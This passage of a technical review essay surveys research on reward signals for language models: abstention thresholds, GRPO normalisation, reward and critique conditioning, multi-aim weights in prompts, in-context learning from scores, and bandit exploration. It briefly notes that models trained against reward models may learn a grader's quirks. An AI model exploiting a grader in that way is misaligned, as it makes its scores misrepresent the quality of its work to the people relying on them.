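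The example therefore supports putting more in the prompt, but only the marking rule is needed, and the grade on an attempt can stay hidden. Even the rule is unnecessary when the model can infer it from the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, remark that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. If the penalties in training followed that pattern, a policy could learn to be more careful about lifts even if the prompt never stated a number.

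### Do models follow a threshold they can read?

The table is based on the assumption that a model will act on the threshold when it reads it. Researchers tested this repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, at first on models that had not been specifically trained to do so.

Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of early 2026. With a penalty of 1 for mistakes, stating the scoring rule raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4, from 0.07 to 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro, which could answer far more of the questions correctly. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

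The same researchers compared two smaller OpenAI models. With no marking rule stated, GPT-5-mini declined 63 per cent of the questions and got 16.0 per cent right, while o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and o4-mini got 20.2 per cent. GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first because it declined so many questions, which was a sensible response when it had been given no marking rule.

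In other tests, models responded only partly to the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured how confident Google's Gemma 27B was in its answers and then varied the threshold in its instructions. With no threshold, the model tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39 per cent. When given a threshold, it leaned towards caution, and a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. If the model had applied the rule exactly, it would have offset a full point.

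*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports the most sceptical results. Moon tested twelve versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained 20 per cent of the time on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. The models responded much more to a reminder that they could abstain than to the threshold.

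Small models may simply estimate their own accuracy poorly, so Moon gave them the probability that their answer was correct and asked them whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching between answering and abstaining exactly where the rule requires. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, but its abstention rate on ordinary questions still changed by only 3.4 points.

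Moon also let software make the comparison. It asked each model whether its answer was true, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. This system answered 46 per cent of the questions at t = 0.5, 17 per cent at 0.75 and 4 per cent at 0.9. The models' responses evidently contained some usable information about their reliability that their decisions didn't reflect. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of questions and applied it to a harder set at t = 0.75, the system did worse than it would have by always abstaining.

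### Training on stated thresholds

It may still be possible to teach a model to use the number. The obvious method is to state a threshold in each training prompt and apply the matching penalty. Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, with thresholds drawn at random between 0 and 1. But the trained model refused and made mistakes at about the same rates whatever threshold the prompt stated.

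*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, the rewards are −1 and 0 at a threshold of t = 0.5, and −9 and 0 at t = 0.9. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1 for the wrong answers and 1 for the abstentions in both cases. The threshold likewise has no effect on the advantages in any other group with only two different rewards. At every threshold, a right answer earns more than an abstention, and an abstention earns more than a mistake, so the threshold changes only the size of the gap between the two rewards, and the division removes that difference. Groups with all three outcomes retain some information about the threshold, but they were rare and became rarer during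 training.

This qualifies the earlier reply about weighted sums, which depends on the update preserving the sizes of rewards. In the brevity example, suppose all the answers in a group are right and half are long. After the division, the update favors brevity as strongly as it would favor correctness in a group of short answers of which half are right, even though brevity counts for less than a third as much as correctness in the grader's reward. The training method can therefore change the relative weights a developer chose.

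He and colleagues therefore subtracted the mean but left out the division. The penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so without the division a few questions with high thresholds could dominate the update. To prevent this, they multiplied all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ, raising b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. This shrinks the rewards at high thresholds without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. A model with 4 billion parameters then abstained on about 19 per cent of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49 per cent at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. When they restored the division, the results for different thresholds became nearly identical again.

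On competition mathematics, abstention rose steadily as the threshold increased in steps of 0.01, even slightly beyond the highest threshold used in training. So a single policy can learn a trade-off that varies, if it can read the setting and the update preserves the differences between settings. But a model that can read the threshold may still misjudge what it knows. On one test of obscure facts, where the small model knew fewer than 5 per cent of the answers, its accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 38 percentage points.

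In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had less success. They trained Qwen3-14B with stated thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. In one of several variants, they showed the model all three thresholds but always scored it as if the threshold were 0.75, a control to check whether the reward has to match the prompt. None of the changes they tested gave consistent gains. However, their runs used only 504 questions, compared with 30,000 for He and colleagues. Their rewards were 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, which is the same as fixing b at 1. He and colleagues found that this setting failed to separate the thresholds in their own experiments. The two results may therefore agree better than they seem to.

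Terven and colleagues got better results by training a copy of the model to judge whether answers were right and releasing only those it rated above the threshold. On one set of trivia questions, the system answered 30.9 per cent, up from 20.2 per cent when the original model's own confidence was the filter, and its error rate fell from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. On a second set, it still did worse than never answering.

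Moon tried supervised training on OLMo 3, one of the open models, using examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at an unfamiliar 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64 per cent at 0.3, 27 at 0.5 and 5 at 0.75. But an unrelated instruction could override whatever it had learned about the threshold. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model answered 93 per cent of questions.

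### Can a model report the weights it has learned?

If training can teach a model a trade-off without explaining it, the model might still be able to describe the trade-off afterwards. That would further weaken the objection, because a developer could ask the model what it had learned and correct it.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning models to make choices that followed particular numerical weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet when choosing a flat. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When asked afterwards how much each attribute counted, the models gave figures that matched the weights they had learned. Further training on such reports made the models' reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to decisions that the fine-tuning had not covered.

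*Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) found something similar for broader tendencies. Models were fine-tuned on examples of risky economic choices, with no description of the pattern, and then described themselves as inclined to take risks. An attitude to risk is also a trade-off, between possible gains and possible losses.

Both teams used supervised fine-tuning, so the models saw the right choice in every example. With only two options, this differs little from reinforcement learning, because a failing score for one option identifies the other as correct. A merged score of 0.7 for a long answer provides much less information, and neither study shows that a model could describe weights learned that way. Models' decisions also don't closely follow the confidence they report. Moon found that models answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their reported confidence was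 above the threshold than when it was below.

### Is one number enough for several aims?

The argument over merged scores is older than its application to language models. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposed that maximising a single numerical reward is sufficient to explain intelligence and its various abilities. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) quotes the earlier paper's claim that such a number "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", along with different attitudes to risk and different balances between the present and the future. Silver and colleagues acknowledged methods that keep several objectives apart, but regarded them as solutions for special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reject this view, argue for keeping the objectives separate, and consider a single number an unsafe basis for very capable systems.

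A weighted sum can rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose one answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for caution, a second scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. Many people would choose the third, but no weighted sum will. If the weights add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so one of the extreme answers gets at least 0.5, while the compromise always gets 0.45. This problem comes from adding the marks. A grader who instead takes the lower of the two marks gives the extremes 0 and the compromise 0.45, which is still a single number for each answer. So for one grader with settled priorities who marks each answer separately, Silver and colleagues have the stronger argument.

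Separate marks are more useful than a combined one when priorities are unsettled. A developer who keeps the marks for accuracy and caution can later decide that caution should count double and recombine them. A developer who stored only a combined mark of 0.7 can't do this, because the separate marks can't be recovered from it. Separate marks also make it easier to notice when gains on one aim come with losses on another.

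None of this changes the policy's input. Silver and colleagues define reward as a special kind of observation that the agent receives. That definition fits an agent that includes its own learning process, but it doesn't fit a language model's policy. If five hidden numbers replaced the one hidden number in the guessing game, the best score would still be zero. For one model to serve people with different priorities, those priorities have to appear in its context, and some training methods write the weights or the desired score into the prompt.

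## What changes when the desired score or criterion is written into the prompt?

In reward conditioning, a developer trains a model on answers that a grader has already scored. The developer writes each score into the prompt that produced the answer, and the model learns to predict the answer from the prompt and the score. Bad answers stay in the data because an answer that scored 0.2 shows the model what a 0.2 answer looks like. After training, the developer writes a high score into the prompt, and the model produces the kind of answer that received high scores in the training data.

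The model still learns through changes to its weights. When the prompt labels a bad answer as bad, training on that answer makes it more likely only when someone asks for a bad one. After training, the developer chooses the label before the model starts writing, so first-attempt accuracy remains a fair measure.

### What asking for a score does

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such training converges to with unlimited data. For a single answer y to a prompt x, and a requested score g, their result becomes

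π(y | x, g) = π₀(y | x) · P(g | x, y) / P(g | x)

Here π₀ is the policy that generated the old answers, P(g | x, y) is the chance that answer y receives the score g, and P(g | x) is how often answers to x receive that score overall. An answer becomes more likely if it receives the requested score more often than the average answer.

Suppose the old policy solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the grader makes no mistakes. Every right answer scores 1, compared with a tenth of all the policy's attempts. Asking for a 1 therefore makes right answers ten times as likely and rules out wrong ones, so in theory the model is always right. In practice, the main difficulty on a new problem is recognising, while writing, which answers will turn out to be right.

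### From commands to critiques

Before the idea was used in chatbots, Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019) proposed treating reward as an input, so that a program could follow commands such as "get a lot of reward within a set time." *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the method has had the most success with stored data and transformers, the type of network behind language models. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer (2021), which takes as input the history of an episode and the reward it should still collect.

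Korbak, Shi and colleagues applied the idea to pre-training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). For one of their tasks, software scored every sentence of the training text for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. When prompted with the "good" marker, the trained model produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model pre-trained the ordinary way.

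The same study comes close to testing whether a score works better in the text or in the weight update. Two of the rival methods left the score out of the text and used it to set how heavily each sentence counted in the update. Across three tasks, only the method with markers always gave one of the best available compromises between avoiding unwanted text and matching the predictions of GPT-3, a proxy for general ability. It did this even though a marker records only whether the score passed a threshold. But the models were small, with 124 million parameters, and they learned from other people's text. The two rival methods could also only make the model imitate bad text less, whereas a policy gradient pushes it away from its own bad answers. The result therefore favours the prompt over weighting sentences by score, but it doesn't show that the prompt is better than a policy gradient, the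 usual way to use scores in the update.

In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) trained a model on examples containing a worse answer marked "Bad" followed by a better one marked "Good", then prompted it for a good answer. Human judges preferred its summaries 45.3 per cent of the time and those of a model trained by reinforcement learning 30.8 per cent of the time, with ties making up the rest. It also beat a model trained with a label on each answer but no paired example, by 42.3 to 29.6 per cent. The feedback consisted of templates filled in from ratings, so these experiments don't show what a specific critique could add.

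### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, used full critiques as labels. They begin with the complaint about merged scores. One critic writes "The response is redundant but correct", another writes "The response is compact but has many typos", and both comments may become a reward of 0.8. Their method keeps the words and trains a feedback-conditional policy, which produces an answer y given a prompt x and a critique c:

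π(y | x, c) ∝ π₀(y | x) · P(c | x, y)

This is the earlier formula with a critique in place of the score. The symbol ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model writes correct but redundant answers 45 per cent of the time, compact answers with typos 45 per cent, and correct, compact answers 10 per cent. A critic labels 5 per cent of each of the first two kinds "correct and compact", and 90 per cent of the third. Multiplying each kind's frequency by its chance of getting that label gives 0.0225, 0.0225 and 0.09. The third product is two thirds of the total, so a model asked for an answer that earns the label writes a correct, compact one two thirds of the time.

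A numerical score could do the same if only the best answers scored 1.0. Verbal feedback helps more when the data contain hardly any good answers. Luo and colleagues hope that the model can then combine praise for correctness in one critique with praise for compactness in another, as an image generator that has seen bananas and surfers can draw a surfing banana. The formula doesn't provide this ability, because it only reweights answers that the old policy already gives. The ability has to come from what the model knows about language, and the benchmark results don't isolate it.

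The method is also closer to scalar rewards than its title suggests. Luo and colleagues prove that, for any one requested critique, their formula gives the policy that maximises

E[ log P(c | x, y) ] − (distance from π₀)

The first term is a scalar reward, the log probability that the critic would write the requested words. Each critique therefore defines its own scalar reward, and the method trains one model for all of them at once. If the only feedback is a reliable "right" or "wrong", asking for "right" keeps only the old policy's right answers, in their original proportions.

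#### Two stages of training

In the first stage, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters wrote eight answers to each problem. The researchers dropped problems on which all eight were right or all were wrong, then picked one right and one wrong answer for each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, critiqued both answers. The Qwen model then learned to predict each answer from the problem and the critique.

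The second stage is online, so the model trains on new answers that it generates itself. The software draws a favourable critique from a pool and asks the model for an answer that would deserve it. GPT-5-nano then writes its own critique of the answer, and the model trains on the answer paired with the critique it received. If the model is asked for clear, correct work and writes a muddled answer, it learns to associate that answer with criticism for being muddled.

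The main comparison was with GRPO, which trains on numerical scores, here produced by GPT-5-nano from the same instructions. Another was with rejection sampling, which trains only on answers that pass a correctness check. The figures are average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
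| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional, first stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The two-stage method roughly tied with the best version of GRPO on both sets. Putting words in the prompt was therefore a workable substitute for using a numerical score in the update, but it did not clearly improve accuracy. These tests may favor the numerical score, since they measure whether the final answer is right, which a score conveys well.

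The experiment still used scores and checks. Correctness determined which answers entered the first stage, GPT-5-nano was given the reference answer when it wrote its critiques, and its numerical scores determined which critiques entered the favourable pool.

#### Does the model follow the request?

After the first stage, the model solved 68.5 per cent of the problems on a mathematics test when the prompt requested a wholly favourable critique, and 17.1 per cent when it requested a wholly unfavourable one. Qwen's own instruction-following model, told to expect the same two critiques, scored 76.2 and 77.4 per cent. Training taught the model to treat a critique as a request. It could still do well when asked to, even though it had also learned from wrong answers.

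Requests can have side effects, though. A critique that called the answer correct and clear but mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7 to 74.3 per cent. Accuracy fell to 53.9 per cent, despite the request for a correct answer. The model had learned which answers tend to receive such comments, and those may have been the weaker ones in its data.

Requests for brevity made training unstable in the online stage. Short answers received praise for being concise, and training on that praise made later answers even shorter. When the researchers removed critiques about length from the pool, answers grew steadily longer, as often happens when a model is trained on mathematics with GRPO.

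Hübotter and colleagues object that methods of this kind treat feedback as a goal to reach. Training on a failed attempt and its critique teaches the model what sort of answer draws that critique, but doesn't use the critique to find which step was wrong.

### Several aims in one prompt

A prompt can also hold several scores. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) scored existing answers for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour with separate reward models, which are trained to grade text as people would. They wrote the scores after each prompt and trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to predict the answers.

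Few answers in the data scored well on two aims at once, so the researchers then had the model write new ones. They prompted it for the maximum score on every aim but one and a random score on the remaining aim. Software discarded any answer that fell below a threshold on all the aims, and the model trained on the rest.

A user of the finished model gives each aim a weight, and a rule turns the weights into target scores. With two aims, an aim with a weight of at least one half gets the maximum target, and one with a smaller weight w gets a target a fraction 2w of the way up the range. A user who wants 80 per cent harmlessness and 20 per cent helpfulness therefore requests the top harmlessness score and a helpfulness score 40 per cent of the way up. The full procedure took 153 hours of GPU time. Training a separate model by reinforcement learning for each of five settings took 1,477 hours,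 and Yang and colleagues found that it gave worse trade-offs.

More recent methods return to reinforcement learning and put the reward weights in the prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, begin a prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The reward is then 0.8 times the harmlessness score plus 0.2 times the helpfulness score. The prompt contains the marking rule but not the grade, as the guessing game required. *ParetoSlider* (2026) applies the same idea to image generators.

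Training on mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model with a much narrower range of trade-offs. Lee and colleagues therefore had a second procedure choose the weights during training, shifting them towards those on which the current policy performed worst.

In the paper's example, the question is which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists animals. With equal weights, it adds advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

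*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also puts weights in the prompt, but adds a penalty when the average scores stray too far from the requested balance. The paper illustrates the need for the penalty with a simulated fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. When policies were trained on a plain weighted sum, one activity tended to dominate.

### Can one model cover the range?

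A single model can balance two or three aims according to weights written in the prompt. In tests by He, Yang and colleagues, the model's scores exactly followed the order of the requested weights. Rewards-in-Context was less consistent, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.91 on two pairs of aims, where 1 is perfect. Lee and colleagues' single model matched or beat eleven separately trained ones, using 9 hours of GPU time instead of 102.

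Each of these papers finds its own method best, and each evaluates answers mainly with reward models rather than people. As a check, Lee and colleagues rescored the existing answers with reward models that weren't used in training. Their own method stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context's results collapsed. A model that learns to match a particular grader's scores may be learning that grader's quirks, although training that uses the score only to update the weights carries this risk too.

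Length is easier to judge, because software can count tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems that ended with an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens". The reward was

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 · |requested length − actual length|

so missing the target by 1,000 tokens cost 0.3. They used GRPO, whose division by the standard deviation had erased the differences between confidence thresholds. It should do less harm here, because changing the requested length changes which answers in a group score highest, and not just by how much.

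L1's average output length was within about 3 per cent of the target on mathematics and within 20 to 40 per cent on other subjects. Accuracy rose steadily with the length allowed. A model trained without length control, under the same overall limit, was about one percentage point more accurate, and a version of L1 that treated the target length as a maximum closed that gap. At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 beat an earlier method that cut the reasoning off by 20 to 25 points. *BudgetThinker* (2025) describes a related method that inserts control markers while the model is writing, and reports an average accuracy gain of 4.9 per cent over its baselines across the lengths tested.

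### Lucky outcomes

Reward conditioning learns which choices came before a high score, even though the score was sometimes due to luck. The usual policy gradient avoids this weakness.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a simple example, here with numbers filled in. A safe option always gives a reward of 0.9. A gamble gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The policy that generated the data chose each option half the time. Every reward of 1 in the data came from the gamble, so a model trained on that data and asked for a reward of 1 always gambles and gets 0.1 on average. A policy gradient increases average reward, so it moves the model towards the safe option.

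Asking for 0.9 would solve this, but no request works in their next example. A good option succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 10 per cent, and the old policy chose the good one once in every ten tries. In 100 tries, that gives 9 successes from 10 tries of the good option and 9 from 90 tries of the bad one. A model asked for success therefore picks each option half the time and succeeds in 50 per cent of cases, when always picking the good option would succeed in 90 per cent.

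Fresh data can fix the second case. If the model makes 100 new tries after the first round of training, 45 are successes with the good option and 5 are successes with the bad one, so after another round it picks the good option 90 per cent of the time. An online stage like Luo and colleagues' has this advantage over training once on stored answers. Fresh data would not help the gambler who keeps asking for a 1, because after the first round the new data contain only gambles.

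Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Under their assumptions, the gap between the requested score and the average score obtained is at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, α is the share of the data that reached the requested score, and H is the number of steps. With no luck involved, ε is zero and so is the gap. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens as the requested score becomes rarer and the task longer.

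Luck poses little risk when a language model writes a proof for a reliable checker, because the same proof always gets the same verdict. Luck matters more when an answer's score depends on an unpredictable user or an inconsistent grader. It also plays a part when a careless guess at a multiple-choice question is right, because the reasoning behind it gets the same label as a sound argument.

### Requests outside the training data

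*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that, in its tests on stored data, performance usually tracked the requested score up to roughly the highest score in the data, then dropped sharply when the request went higher. The model had no examples with scores that high.

When a prompt requests scores for several aims, the combination can be unreachable even if each score is ordinary on its own. For example, the data may contain very funny answers and very helpful ones but none that are both. Yang and colleagues' rule for turning weights into targets is partly a way to avoid such requests, and it worked better than scaling each target in proportion to its weight. A prompt that states weights avoids the problem because it doesn't request particular scores, and the model learns what is attainable through reinforcement learning.

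Models can handle weights they weren't trained on. He, Yang and colleagues trained a model on eleven weightings of two aims, from all the weight on one to all the weight on the other. It handled new weightings without an obvious loss of quality, though these all lay between ones used in training. Lee and colleagues went a little further. They trained a policy on one pair of aims, then named a different pair in the prompt. The policy still covered most of the range of trade-offs, four to five times as much as the untrained model did with the same prompts. However, both pairs included helpfulness, so only one of the two aims was new.

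## Can a model improve just by reading its own scores?

Reward conditioning puts a desired score in the prompt, after training has taught the model what such scores mean. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and show the model the scores its earlier attempts received, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. These can be the same scores that GRPO would use to update the weights, so this method comes close to testing only the effect of where the reward is used.

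### The loop

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the 2021 paper that defended a single numerical reward. In its method, a model attempts a task and a grader gives the attempt a numerical score. Software adds the attempt and its score, labeled "Reward", to the prompt, and the model tries the same task again. In one version, the instructions alternate between asking for an answer completely different from every earlier attempt and asking for one that will score higher. In another, the model chooses between the two each time.

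One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 played the game and, under a separate prompt, also graded each step with 0, 1 or 3 points according to whether 24 still seemed reachable. In one attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the first step was 10 − 4 = 6, which earned 3 points. The second was 13 − 6 = 7, which earned 0 because 7 and 9 can't make 24. These scores gave the model reason to keep the first step and change the second, and (13 − 9) × 6 does make 24. Scoring each step therefore helped the model more than a single score for the whole attempt would have.

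ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, awards up to 100 points for completing parts of a task. The table shows GPT-4.1 mini's best score on each task over repeated attempts, averaged over all tasks.

| Method | Game of 24, solved | ScienceWorld, points |
|---|---|---|
| Reading past attempts and scores | 90% | 88 |
| Self-Refine (the model criticises its attempts in words) | 47% | 83 |
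| Reflexion (the model writes reflections on its attempts) | 44% | 74 |
| Best of many independent attempts | 49% | 75 |

In a creative writing test, an automated judge preferred the method's passages to those from Reflexion 59 per cent of the time and to those from Self-Refine 86 per cent of the time. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B solved 47 per cent of the problems with the method and 43 per cent with Self-Refine. When the model reasoned at length before answering, it solved 80 per cent with the method and 83 per cent with Self-Refine.

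In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 scored its own play, so the scores added no outside information. The gain must have come from using what the model could already recognise to guide what it wrote next. This is possible because checking whether 7 and 9 can make 24 is easier than finding a solution.

### Removing the scores

Song, Moeini and colleagues tested whether the attempts in the prompt were enough without the scores. In one test, they set every score to zero. In another, they removed the scores and only asked for a different answer each time. Performance dropped in both tests, and it also dropped when the prompt kept only the last three attempts.

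But these tests don't isolate the effect of the score. A row of zeros is false information because it marks good attempts as failures, and the second test changed the instructions as well as removing the scores. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by running the same kind of loop with Qwen-3.5-9B on two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld. In different runs, the prompt showed the true scores, reversed scores that gave the worst attempts the best marks, random scores, or no scores.

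All four versions clearly improved over independent attempts, by similar amounts. Reversed scores did slightly worse than true ones on the programming problems, so the scores had some effect, but random scores and no scores did about as well as true ones. Telling the model to explore or to reason about the rewards did not change this.

In these runs, the model's own attempts accumulated in the prompt, so both the attempts and the scores differed between versions. Kwon and colleagues therefore also gave six models fixed sets of five attempts and changed only the scores. Of 360 pairings of a model with a programming problem, 213 showed no improvement over answering without the attempts. Another 133 improved, but no more with true scores than with random or reversed ones. True scores beat both in only 14 pairings.

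That last figure probably understates the effect of scores. If scores made no difference and results never tied, true scores would come first by luck in at least a third of the improved pairings, or about 49, but they did so in only 14. Ties, which counted against the scores, must therefore have been common. This made the test less sensitive, though it still gives no sign of a large effect.

A further experiment measured how often the model reproduced a program it had been shown. With no examples in the prompt, 16.3 per cent of its answers matched one of ten stored attempts. With the ten attempts in the prompt but no scores, 34.3 per cent did, and the model copied the worst attempt more often (3.1 per cent of the time) than the best (1.8 per cent). Adding the true scores lowered the figure for the worst attempt to 2.5 per cent and raised the figure for the best to 3.0, which is the direction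 reinforcement learning would push them. But the researchers estimated that adding a score changed the probability of repeating an attempt only about 14 per cent as much as including the attempt did. Shuffled or corrupted attempts helped as much as real ones, provided they were relevant to the task.

### When the score is the only source

An earlier study, *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. The researchers had models sort short texts into categories, such as assigning a bank customer's question to one of 77 topics. Software recorded whether each guess was correct, and later prompts included a sample of past questions and guesses with these verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions it had not seen rose from 6.2 to 72.2 per cent. When the researchers removed or inverted the verdicts, almost all the improvement disappeared.

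Much of this learning depended on the software keeping only the correct guesses. When the prompt included every past guess with its verdict, the model mostly failed to learn, although showing it a random sample of past guesses partly restored learning. The score was thus most useful for choosing what the model read, and a prompt of correct guesses is nearly the same as a prompt of worked examples.

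The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. A model that rereads its own program can often find the bug without a score, and in ScienceWorld the simulator's replies already show what each action did. But a customer's question doesn't show which of 77 labels the bank uses for it. Monea and colleagues also tested meaningless category names such as "label5". On a task with 150 categories, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy still rose from 0.8 to 27.6 per cent when the software kept only its correct guesses. Without the scores, accuracy did not improve. The model could not have known beforehand what "label5" meant, so the information came from the scores.

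Song, Moeini and colleagues tried something similar with numerical scores. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. They scored each attempt by the share of the real abstract's wording that it recovered. After 200 rounds the score had reached 0.59, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts and 0.46 for Reflexion. A longer text can raise such a score without being more accurate, so the model may partly have learned from its scores to write more, rather than learning about the papers.

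### What happens inside the model

If a model adjusts to scores in its prompt, its internal activity should differ depending on whether things are going well. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) looked for such a difference in Qwen3-8B, using a game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and sees only +1 or −1 after each try. Once the player works out the criterion, it succeeds on the first try.

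Qwen read 300 imaginary games written by Claude Opus 4.6 instead of playing the game itself, and the researchers recorded its activity as it read. In the first paragraph after the discovery, they compared the activity before and after the point where the text met the criterion. The average difference gave them a direction in the model's activity, which they called the value axis. On games with 25 new criteria, more than 95 per cent of the time, a word from after that point scored higher on this axis than a word from before it. The +1 for that paragraph had not yet arrived, so the axis reflected expected success, which the model could infer from earlier feedback.

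Outside the game, on competition mathematics, activity along the same direction was higher when Qwen would go on to call its answer correct, and it fell just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. It was also usually higher for working code than for the same code with errors added. When the researchers directly increased this activity, Qwen backtracked less and said more often that its answer would be right. Decreasing it had the reverse effects. The activity therefore influences whether the model persists with an approach, and a model needs such an influence to act on a score.

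Scores can affect this measure without being in the prompt. The researchers trained 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word from a list, using a method that updates the weights from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred word ranked highest on the value axis in 21 per cent of trials before training, roughly what chance would give, and in 36 per cent afterwards. When asked to use the preferred word in variable names, the trained models also wrote code with fewer comments, as they did when pushed up the axis. The training feedback had changed the model's internal estimate of how well it was doing, even though that feedback never appeared in its context. All of these results come from a single fairly small model.

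### Trying too few options

A score gives no information about an option nobody has tried. Researchers study this problem with the multi-armed bandit, a game in which each of several buttons gives a reward with its own unknown probability. The player has to divide a limited number of presses between exploring the buttons and exploiting the best one found so far. If the best button gives a reward 60 per cent of the time, its first press fails 40 per cent of the time, and a player who gives up on it then will never learn that it is the best.

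Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave this game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, with the full history of presses and payouts in the prompt. In the main version, one of five buttons paid 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 settled on a worse button in more than 60 per cent of runs and never went back to the best one. Only one of the many combinations of model and prompt explored well: GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a software-calculated summary of each button's average payout. When the raw history replaced the summary, some runs again abandoned the best button.

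Those models are now several generations old, but a later study, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), identified the weakness more precisely by testing Google's Gemma 2 models. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the largest model (27 billion parameters) tried only 65 per cent of the buttons on average, and the smallest (2 billion) tried 40 per cent. When one button appeared many times in the history, the small model chose it 96 per cent of the time even if its rewards were low, much as Qwen copied poor programs. The largest model mostly avoided that mistake but kept pressing the best button it had found.

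It did this even when it had worked out which button to press. The researchers asked it to apply a standard formula that adds a bonus to each button's average payout, with larger bonuses for buttons pressed less often. It identified the right button in 87 per cent of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 per cent of the time.

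The 27-billion-parameter model performed nearly as well as the formula when the software made it try every button once at the start. So the model could use the scores it had, but on its own it did not collect enough of them. The alternating instructions in the Game of 24 dealt with the same weakness by telling the model when to try something new.

### Training a model to use its scores

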